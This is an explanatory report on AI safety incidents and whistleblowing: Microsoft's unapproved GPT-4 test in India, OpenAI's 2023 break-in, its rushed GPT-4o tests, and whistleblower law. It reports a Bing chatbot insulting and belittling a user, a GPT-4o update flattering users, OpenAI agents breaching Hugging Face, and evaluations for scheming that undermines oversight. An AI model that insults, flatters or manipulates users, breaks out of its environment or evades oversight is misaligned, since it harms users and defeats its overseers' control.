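Sayidali and her co-authors use the Hugging Face break-in to show the difference this would make. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and had warned a government body. The danger might have been too small for SB 53 to cover but specific enough for the federal bill.

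In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several weaknesses. Employees who report a danger rather than a breach of federal law would also have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could point to a token effort and argue that the employee had no protection. The bill would probably not cover people at outside organisations, possibly including METR, that test models without a paid contract.

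The bill would also restrict contracts less than the signatories wanted. A company couldn't enforce a nondisclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but it could still ask staff to sign an intimidating one. Gitau and colleagues recommend a ban, modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17, on agreements that discourage reporting.

The bill would not protect a person who went to the press. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that the United States has never protected employees who take a concern directly to the public. They propose protecting these employees when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Their proposal closely resembles the letter's fourth principle.

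### The EU reporting channel

The EU's AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose models, opened a channel for insiders in November 2025. The channel takes reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, so it does not cover dangers that involve no breach. But the Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that ignored such a risk could be breaking European law even if its conduct was legal in the United States.

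EU whistleblower law, which OpenAI summarises in an appendix to its policy, also comes closest to the fourth principle. The law may protect people who go public if they have already reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. It may also protect them if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent or obvious danger, or that an official report would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The time limits help determine when an employee can treat a process as having failed, which the letter's signatories left open.

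These rules protect reports about breaches of EU law, and OpenAI applies the appendix only in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees. The rules would not help a researcher in San Francisco who published confidential evidence of a danger that broke no US law.

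## A named account later confirmed: the GPT-4 test in India

The right-to-warn letter gave no examples, but Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its signatories, gave one to the New York Times on the day the letter came out. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review powerful models before release. Microsoft told the paper that the test had not used GPT-4, but within three days of publication it admitted that Kokotajlo was right.

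### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

A new OpenAI model can reach the public through either OpenAI or Microsoft. In a statement of its safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described how the two companies were supposed to control these releases. They established the board's processes in 2021, before any law required such reviews, and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold had to go to the board for review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would presumably include its use in a search engine.

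Teams from the companies prepared records for the board of how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. Where appropriate, this work included trying to make the model misbehave and bringing in outside testers. The board also considered what the model could do. Microsoft then separately reviewed the product containing the model to check that its safeguards worked.

The board had members from both Microsoft and OpenAI, but the main press reports on the India test don't name them. Readers of those reports can't tell whether the people at Microsoft who ran the test also sat on the board, or whether OpenAI's representatives could have blocked the test.

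The DSB was also separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the whole company and dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Both boards seem to have learned of the test only after it had begun.

### The test and the complaint about "Sidney"

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Microsoft had it much earlier. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's vice president for search, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with the company in the summer of 2022. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India under the code name Sydney since late 2020, and in 2022 it used an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing tests there. The press reports don't give the day the GPT-4 tests began or how many people took part.

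On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) gives the post's title as "this AI chatbot “Sidney” is misbehaving". Mollman's Fortune article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023) describes the exchange. Gupta wrote that the chatbot had turned rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, and the chatbot called that a "futile and desperate attempt".

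Gupta had also sworn at the chatbot and become more aggressive as the conversation went on, so this was not a typical search. But the news site Semafor found that another user on the forum had written that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered didn't seem to know what the product was and asked whether the post was about Bing.

Microsoft's later admission about the test doesn't establish that GPT-4 wrote the replies in Gupta's post, and nobody has publicly shown that it did. Microsoft had been running Sydney on earlier models for two years, and Gupta may have been talking to one of those. Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were genuine. Still, Gupta's complaint may well have involved GPT-4. Its date falls in the right period, and the replies closely resemble those that Bing users received in February 2023, when the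 chatbot ran on GPT-4. Kokotajlo also said that the safety board had learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

### How the test came to light

News of the test came out over more than three years, and the people with the most right to know about it sometimes heard after others did.

| When | Who learned of it | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Forum users and a Microsoft support worker | A chatbot in India was insulting people |
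| After the test began | The safety board | The test was under way, according to Kokotajlo |
| After a board meeting | Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director | The test had taken place |
| February 2023 | The public | Microsoft had tested Sydney in India, on "earlier models" |
| 4 June 2024 | New York Times readers | Kokotajlo said the model was GPT-4 and lacked approval, and Microsoft denied using GPT-4 |
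| By 7 June 2024 | The public | Microsoft admitted that Kokotajlo was right |
| By April 2026 | The public | Altman had reportedly not told OpenAI's directors |

### What outsiders found in February 2023

Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were sharing strange and hostile conversations. In the best-known one, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him.

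Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, then found Gupta's November post. He wrote on Mastodon that Microsoft seemed to have used Sydney experimentally in India and Indonesia before the American launch, and that users there had noticed some of the same problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, at first thought it was a hoax, but later brought the find to a wider audience in his newsletter.

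Microsoft's public answers were incomplete. Spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told the technology site The Verge that Sydney was the name of an older chat feature that ran on "earlier models" and was first tested in India in late 2020. This reasonably described the 2020 tests, which took place two years before GPT-4 existed. But reporters were asking about a complaint from November 2022, and a reader of the statement would have assumed that Indian users had seen only older technology.

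Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The forum post showed that this was wrong, and he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. His mistake suggests that the people running the chatbot had not read the complaints. Marcus suspected that they had read them and gone ahead anyway. Neither the forum post nor Microsoft's statements can show which happened.

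Senior executives also argued that Microsoft needed the public's help to find such faults. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that they would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, later told Wired that Microsoft had done a lot of work on a "safety harness" before launching Sydney with GPT-4. But he said a company has to align a model in the world "and not in some simulation", according to HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready*.

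The tests in India are a problem for this argument. They took place outside the lab and produced a complaint about this kind of behaviour more than two months before the public launch, but the team missed it. After the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns because long chats seemed to confuse the model, but it could have tried that limit in November.

By the end of February 2023, outsiders knew where Microsoft had tested the chatbot, roughly when, and how badly it had sometimes behaved. Semafor criticised the company for not disclosing the tests. But nobody outside had established that the tests involved GPT-4, and the public didn't know about the safety board that should have approved them.

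In its statement for the UK summit that autumn, Microsoft said GPT-4 had gone through the DSB's process. It also described repeated attempts to make Bing's chatbot misbehave before a "limited release preview". Its account of the launch doesn't mention that people in India had already used the model.

### What OpenAI's directors learned

According to later reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's directors about the missing approval. The New Yorker covered the episode in an April 2026 investigation, which Madhyamam summarised in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). By this account, someone told Tasha McCauley about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* also describes Altman as present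 but silent on the subject, and notes that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations in the report it was covering.

Madhyamam's summary is unclear about who at OpenAI knew of the test. According to the summary, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. If both statements are right, the advice must have come from people below the leadership, or "leadership" must mean the directors. The second reading fits better with the criticism of Altman, since his silence would not be odd if he had never heard of the test. But the summary doesn't establish when he found out, and whether he kept something from the board depends largely on that date.

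The Wall Street Journal had reported a similar warning in 2023. According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing its technology into Bing. The warning concerned the public launch, so it doesn't confirm that OpenAI objected to the test in India, but it makes a disagreement between the two companies about how fast to move more believable.

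Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed the right-to-warn letter, said that OpenAI had "kind of completely ignored" the episode.

### Kokotajlo's account and Microsoft's denial

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, so he was free to criticise OpenAI. He described the test in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished.

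He brought up India to illustrate a wider complaint, which was that OpenAI had safety procedures but they rarely seemed to slow anything down. He made four claims about the test:

- Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022.
- Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4.
- Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval first.
- The board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests.

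Kokotajlo was a named source, but much of his account on 4 June 2024 was second-hand. He said that other people had told him about the missing approval, and he attributed the claim about GPT-4 to what colleagues believed.

Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing in 2022 didn't depend on his predictions about AI, and Microsoft had the records to check it. But a reader might also have discounted it because he told the Times that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, far higher than many researchers would.

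Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, rejected the account. The Times paraphrased him as saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 "or any OpenAI models". He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the company's safety record, but the statement the paper quoted did not address India.

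Shaw's denial was plausible, because Microsoft had its own language models. It was also much more definite than the 2023 statement about "earlier models", which had left open who made them. If the denial had stood, Kokotajlo's story would have amounted to a rumour among OpenAI's staff, which Microsoft had contradicted on the record.

### When Microsoft changed its answer

Sources disagree about when Microsoft withdrew the denial. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker's article of 7 April 2026. But Transformer, a weekly newsletter about AI, had already reported on 7 June 2024 that Microsoft denied the claim to the New York Times and then, after publication, admitted that Kokotajlo was telling the truth.

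Microsoft changed its answer between 4 and 7 June 2024, not in April 2026, since a newsletter from June 2024 had already reported the change. The later date probably comes from a misunderstanding about which article the confirmation followed. The original denial is still in circulation because the NZ Herald's copy of the Times story carries it without the correction.

In Transformer's summary, Kokotajlo claimed that OpenAI let Microsoft use GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft's admission therefore seems to cover both the model and the missing approval. It doesn't cover what the safety board did afterwards.

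Shaw may have given the wrong answer in good faith. A spokesman for a company of Microsoft's size depends on what colleagues tell him, and the people he asked may not have known which model the Bing team had used eighteen months earlier. That would still be troubling, because it would mean Microsoft could not readily say where it had first tried one of the most powerful AI models of the day on the public.

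Microsoft had told the British government that the joint safety board's processes dated from 2021. This weakens another possible defence, suggested by Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" to the board, that the DSB did not yet exist in 2022 and so Microsoft did not need its approval. The companies may have reorganised or renamed the board since 2021, which would explain Shaw's wording but would not excuse the test.

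### Sworn evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed the charitable mission he had helped fund and enriched themselves. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

Because the verdict was based on timing, the court did not decide whether OpenAI or Microsoft had skipped safety reviews. But witnesses at the trial gave several accounts of those reviews under oath, and opposing lawyers could challenge them.

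Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, as a witness on 7 May. She testified about the test in India and said the model had posed no great risk. This is the most useful assessment of the danger from anyone who worked at OpenAI, because Campbell had little reason to play it down. Musk's side would have gained from a more alarming answer, and she had already criticised the company's approach to safety when she left.

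The missing review still matters even if she is right. The companies had agreed to examine a powerful model before release because they couldn't be sure in advance what it would do. One harmless result is weak evidence about whether Microsoft would have waited for approval of a more dangerous model.

Campbell also said that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward products during her time there, The Mendocino Voice reported. After Altman's return in November 2023, she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. These are concerns about process, and stating them under oath doesn't make them evidence of a particular event.

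The jury also watched parts of recorded testimony from McCauley, who had joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and resigned after Altman's reinstatement. She said the nonprofit's structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed, and that she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She listed lying and resistance to oversight among their concerns about Altman. The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony doesn't mention India, so it supports a general complaint about his candour but not the specific story about the board meeting.

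Helen Toner, another director who had voted to dismiss Altman, gave similar evidence. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, told Altman in cross-examination that Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati had accused him of dishonesty, including about the company's safety processes. Molo was summarising to help his client, and the judge reminded jurors that a lawyer's questions are not facts. But Toner had already said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had, on multiple occasions, given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

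Altman accepted that trust between him and the board had broken down. He testified that he had not tried to deceive the directors, and he called what had happened "misunderstandings". He did not address India in the answers included in KTVU's updates.

OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who sits on its board, as a witness in defence of its safety work. Kolter said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and he estimated that about 200 people there worked on safety. He joined the board in August 2024, almost two years after the test, so he could speak about OpenAI's later practice but not about what its directors knew in 2022.

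### The separate dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Some reports of the trial mix up the India test with an allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a version of GPT-4 and a missing safety review.

In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. In the India case, Microsoft ran the test, and the criticism of Altman is that he didn't tell OpenAI's directors about it. A reader who confuses the two cases might think that Microsoft had admitted skipping the review of GPT-4 Turbo, or that Altman had launched the test in India.

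The evidence about India is also stronger than the evidence for the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, because Microsoft has admitted what it did in India. Molo put the GPT-4 Turbo allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School appearing as a paid expert on how nonprofits should be run. Schizer had no first-hand knowledge of the release. He answered on the assumption that Molo would prove the facts, and said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer was an opinion about what directors should do if the allegation is true, so it adds no evidence for the allegation.

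Campbell thought the early GPT-4 tested in India was not very dangerous, but by Schizer's reasoning a board should still object when someone bypasses the review.

### A concealed incident with little known harm

Kokotajlo's account meets the definition of a concealed incident, unlike the complaints about Copilot Designer, computing power and exit contracts. The test took place in the last months of 2022. Microsoft knew about it because it ran the test, and it hadn't obtained the safety board's approval. OpenAI's directors reportedly didn't hear about the test through any formal channel. Madhyamam reported that users in India weren't told which model they were talking to.

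The test in India appears to have required the board's approval, as Kokotajlo thought it did. The companies' rule covered downstream deployment as well as releases, and the people using Bing in India were members of the public, not hired testers. Microsoft also later put GPT-4 through the joint process, which suggests that it was the kind of model the board was meant to examine. Microsoft's strongest objection would be that a limited test is not a release, and that an early version of GPT-4 may not have reached the threshold for review. But Microsoft is not known to have disputed the need for approval after it admitted using the model.

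Microsoft acknowledged as early as February 2023 that it had tested a chatbot in India, so it is debatable whether it concealed anything. But it described the models only as "earlier" and did not disclose that it had bypassed the safety board. The identity of the models and the bypass made an ordinary product trial a breach of the companies' own procedure. Microsoft first gave a false answer when a reporter asked directly about both in 2024.

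The episode counts as an incident because of the broken rule. The known harm is slight. At worst, the test exposed some users to insults like those Gupta received, and even that exchange may have involved an older model. No report links the test to an injury or a crime.

Outsiders had found much of the story before any insider spoke publicly. Schmidt and Marcus showed, using only a public forum, that Microsoft had tested Sydney in India and that users had complained. Insiders later named the model and disclosed that the safety board had not approved its use. These details couldn't have come from the forum, where even Microsoft's representative seemed not to recognise the chatbot.

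Kokotajlo's last claim, that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release, is the hardest to check. Shaw said the board's predecessor had approved the GPT-4 technology that Microsoft released in early 2023. Both men could be right if the board learned of the unauthorised test and then approved the launch anyway. The minutes would show whether its members discussed the India test before approving the launch.

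## Anonymous accounts to reporters: the 2023 break-in and the GPT-4o safety tests

Daniel Kokotajlo gave his account of the test in India under his own name, so readers knew whose account they were comparing with Microsoft's. In July 2024, by contrast, two newspapers published stories about OpenAI based mainly on unnamed sources. On 4 July the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging systems more than a year earlier. On 12 July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, which it had launched in May.

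### What the hacker reached

Two people familiar with the break-in told the Times that, early in 2023, a hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried the full Times story as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

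Nothing suggests that the hacker took any model weights. Staff discussions can still help a rival, who can learn which training methods worked and skip the experiments that failed. The story doesn't specify which details the hacker copied. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so employees may have been discussing an unreleased model at the time of the break-in, but no public evidence shows that the hacker read about it.

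Executives disclosed the break-in to employees at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The break-in stayed secret for about fifteen months after the meeting.

### Why OpenAI kept the break-in quiet

According to the two sources, executives said nothing publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. This fits California's data breach statute, which doesn't cover research notes alone.

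The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the break-in a threat to national security. This is a weaker reason for not calling the FBI. The sources didn't explain how OpenAI had identified the hacker, and the FBI is better able than a software company to find out who an intruder works for. Even a private individual could sell what they stole.

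Some OpenAI employees took the break-in as a warning that China could steal more important technology later, and questioned how seriously the company treated security. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI could also argue that the theft probably did little damage. Daniela Amodei, president of its rival Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had her company's latest technology, which would be a much bigger loss than some forum posts.

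The 2023 break-in at OpenAI is a concealed incident because a hacker breached the company's security and executives knew about it but chose not to tell the public. However, no AI system misbehaved. The same crime could have happened at a carmaker or a bank, and it is not evidence of whether OpenAI's models were safe.

The break-in also differs from the security holes that William Saunders described to the Senate that September, because a hole can exist without anyone using it. OpenAI was more open in August 2026, when it published a technical report on its own agents' breach of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In that case, though, the victim was another company, which could have disclosed the breach itself.

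### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The Times story named only one insider, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team. He had given his account a month earlier in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

In 2023, Aschenbrenner said, he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, what he described as a "major security incident" prompted him to share the memo with a couple of board members. Within days, he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy about this. HR gave him an official warning. By his account, the HR representative told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist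 and unconstructive.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information broke the news, citing one person with knowledge of the situation who said the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It wasn't clear at the time what either man was said to have leaked.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that his supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures AGI would require. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he said was normal at OpenAI. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and a link to some internal slides didn't work for outsiders. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered this already public because OpenAI had announced a four-year plan for the Superalignment team.

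He said OpenAI also made lesser accusations. It said he had been unforthcoming during its investigation because he didn't at first remember who had received the document, and it objected to some of his conversations with outsiders about policy.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns but disagree about whether they led to his firing. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that it was firing him rather than warning him again because of his earlier warning over the memo. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment in June, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In July, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, "and this did not lead to his separation".

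These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the document alone would have led only to a warning, then the memo contributed to his firing, even if the document was the official reason. The HR warning and any written record of the dismissal could settle the question, but neither is public.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he turned down OpenAI equity worth close to a million dollars because he did not want to sign the exit agreement, which would have limited what he could say. He also had something to gain from publicity. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) describes how he published a long essay on the coming of AGI that June and launched a hedge fund based on the same ideas. An investor who predicts that AI secrets will soon be very valuable has a reason to stress how badly a company guards them. But Aschenbrenner says he wrote the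 memo in 2023, well before the fund opened.

### Did he mean the same incident?

The Times reported that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" in his podcast interview. Fortune (2024) wrote the next day that the breach had led him to send his memo to the board. Both treated his "major security incident" as the break-in of early 2023, but the dates don't match.

Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI had addressed the break-in and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company. Aschenbrenner's account of his equity supports her statement about the timing. He told Patel that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", the date on which equity starts to vest, which is a year after joining under the company's standard terms. If those terms applied to him, he started no earlier than about April 2023, the month of the all-hands meeting.

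| | The break-in in the Times | The incident Aschenbrenner described |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Early 2023 | A few weeks after he wrote his memo in 2023 |
| Did he work at OpenAI then? | No, according to the company | Yes, since he had already shown the memo to colleagues |
| What did the board hear? | OpenAI told it about the break-in before he joined | He sent some members his memo afterwards |
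| What did the intruder take? | Details from a staff forum | He didn't say |

Either OpenAI had a second security incident later in 2023, or somebody has the order of events wrong. The published transcript of the interview doesn't settle which, because a footnote says only that an item previously linked at that point "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". Bourgeois seemed to assume that he meant the break-in, perhaps because the Times had asked her about it.

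If there was a second incident, the public knows almost nothing about it except that one researcher thought it was major. That is too little for anyone to investigate, and it would be a mistake to count it as a separate concealed incident. Treating Aschenbrenner as a third witness to the break-in would also be a mistake, though a reader of the Times story could easily make it. A shorter version of the story, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), makes this mistake even easier because it omits Bourgeois's remark about when Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI.

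### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to test new models for their ability to cause severe harm. The tests covered hacking, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act without human help. OpenAI rated models in each area and promised not to release one that still rated "high" or "critical" with safeguards in place. GPT-4o was the first big opportunity to apply these rules.

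Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the GPT-4o safety tests so that the company could meet its launch date. Testers fitted them into a single week. According to the story as republished in the Sun Journal, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three said that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

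Many employees had expected the model to pass. Their complaint was that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, whom the Post also didn't name, gave the company's side. He confirmed that the tests took one week and said this was enough time to complete them, but admitted the schedule had been "squeezed". In April, he and senior leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also did practice runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal advisers, that they would have little time to review the results.

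Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said on the record that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI expected to launch a tested model on the planned date regardless of the new results. It also shows that the date was fixed. The tests could change which version OpenAI released in May, but by this account nobody planned for them to delay the launch.

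In October, Fortune published a more serious version of the story. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites a source who said the safety teams had nine days for the tests and worked more than twenty hours a day. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, but this time she refused. OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

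That source also said the tests were not entirely finished or verified by the launch, although the team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release. This contradicts the preparedness representative, who had said a week was enough to complete the tests. The difference between seven days and nine matters much less and may only reflect what each person counted as testing.

### What OpenAI published about the tests

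OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. It confirms that the review took place. OpenAI wrote that it had run the Preparedness tests throughout the model's development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else.

This makes one week sound less alarming, if the week was only the last round of a longer process. The last round still matters, because the final version of a model can behave differently from earlier ones. OpenAI didn't say how long the sweep took or when it produced the scores, so readers can't use the scores to check whether the tests were finished by 13 May.

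OpenAI brought in two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, to test GPT-4o after it had released the text version, so their findings couldn't have influenced the decision to launch. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks unaided. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, which means undermining human oversight to reach a goal.

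More than 100 outside testers also tried to make the model misbehave, from early March to late June. Much of this testing concerned speech, and OpenAI initially released GPT-4o with text output only, so the June date does not prove that the company launched too early.

The persuasion score is the most disputed result. OpenAI measured how much articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o changed people's political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. Overall, the model was no more persuasive than the writers, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases, which put its score just above the threshold for medium risk.

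According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests and didn't reflect the actual risk. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely, though this is poor evidence about persuasion, since people may never report that a chatbot changed their minds. The system card's section on persuasion doesn't mention any higher ratings. Neither side said when the ratings were made, so they may have come after August.

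The Post's account mostly raises a concern about process, though it is far more specific than Jan Leike's remark about shiny products. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models before releasing them, and it did test GPT-4o. If Fortune's source is right that the tests were unfinished, the complaint is closer to one about an unmet commitment. A confirmed "high" rating would be more serious, because the company's own rule would then have barred the release. There isn't enough public evidence to establish either claim.

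OpenAI's launch of its o1 model that September also raised doubts about its promise of more time. A source told Kahn and colleagues that many of Murati's teams thought o1 wasn't ready, and that researchers were still refining it weeks after the launch. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who served on the board's safety committee, said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluation.

### What the missing names cost

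The Post's sources stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, and Fortune's sources because they feared breaking nondisclosure clauses. Those clauses still applied after OpenAI dropped most of its bans on criticism.

Readers still can't tell whether the person who said "we basically failed" ran the tests or heard about them from a colleague, or whether the Post and Fortune spoke to some of the same people. If they did, the two stories corroborate each other less than they appear to. The company's defence also relies on an unnamed man's account of the fallback plan.

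Anonymous sources can also damage an insider. Two people told Goldman that they had overheard Aschenbrenner at a holiday party telling the head of another company how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the company head both deny this, and the allegation played no part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. Readers have no way to judge whether the claim or the denials are true.

OpenAI's own statements make up for some of this, though more for the break-in than for the tests.

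| What unnamed sources said | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| A break-in happened in early 2023 | Confirmed the incident on the record |
| Executives informed the board | Confirmed on the record |
| The hacker copied design details, and OpenAI did not call the FBI | Not addressed in its quoted statement |
| The GPT-4o tests took one week | Confirmed by its unnamed representative, who called this sufficient |
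| Party invitations went out before testing | Not addressed in the quoted replies |
| Testing was unfinished at launch | Disputed; said it followed a "deliberate and empirical safety process" |
| Later tests gave a higher persuasion rating | Confirmed, but blamed on faulty tests |

The five senators who questioned OpenAI about its exit contracts cited both newspaper stories in the same letter, dated 22 July 2024. They asked how OpenAI protected its models and research from theft, whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, and whether independent experts could test its systems before release. The U.S. Senate copy of the letter contains no direct question about why the company had kept the break-in from the FBI or how long it had spent testing GPT-4o. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI used "rigorous safety protocols at every stage". NDTV's report of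 his letter mentions neither the break-in nor the GPT-4o schedule. Sam Altman added on X that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model.

A year later, OpenAI made a similar admission about GPT-4o under its own name. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model too eager to flatter and agree with users. In a review that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes, the company acknowledged that expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt slightly off". OpenAI had launched the update anyway because users who tried it liked it.

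## Sworn testimony: William Saunders before the Senate

William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, testified under his own name and under oath, unlike the anonymous sources who told reporters about the GPT-4o tests. On 17 September 2024, he told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that flaws in OpenAI's security had, for long periods, left its most advanced models open to theft by its own staff.

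Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the alignment team that later became the Superalignment team. Jan Leike was his manager for much of that time. *William Saunders*, a short biography from METR, an AI testing nonprofit where he also worked, lists his subjects as scalable oversight (helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). He had earlier been a software engineer at Google. He resigned in February 2024, signed the right-to-warn letter that June, and attached it to his testimony.

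Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

### What Saunders said and how he knew it

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) contains most of his claims in about two pages, which he read aloud with small changes. He made other claims in answer to questions. The nonprofit Tech Policy Press published a lightly edited record of the whole hearing, *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024).

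| Claim | How Saunders could know | Was it already public? |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws would have let hundreds of staff steal OpenAI's models | He worked there, but didn't say how he learned of them | Apparently not |
| OpenAI avoided security measures that slowed its researchers | He was one of the researchers | Only in general terms |
| OpenAI set release dates before deciding how much safety work to do | He worked there, but left before GPT-4o and o1 | Largely, from reports about GPT-4o |
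| The Superalignment team struggled to get resources | He was a member | Yes, since May 2024 |
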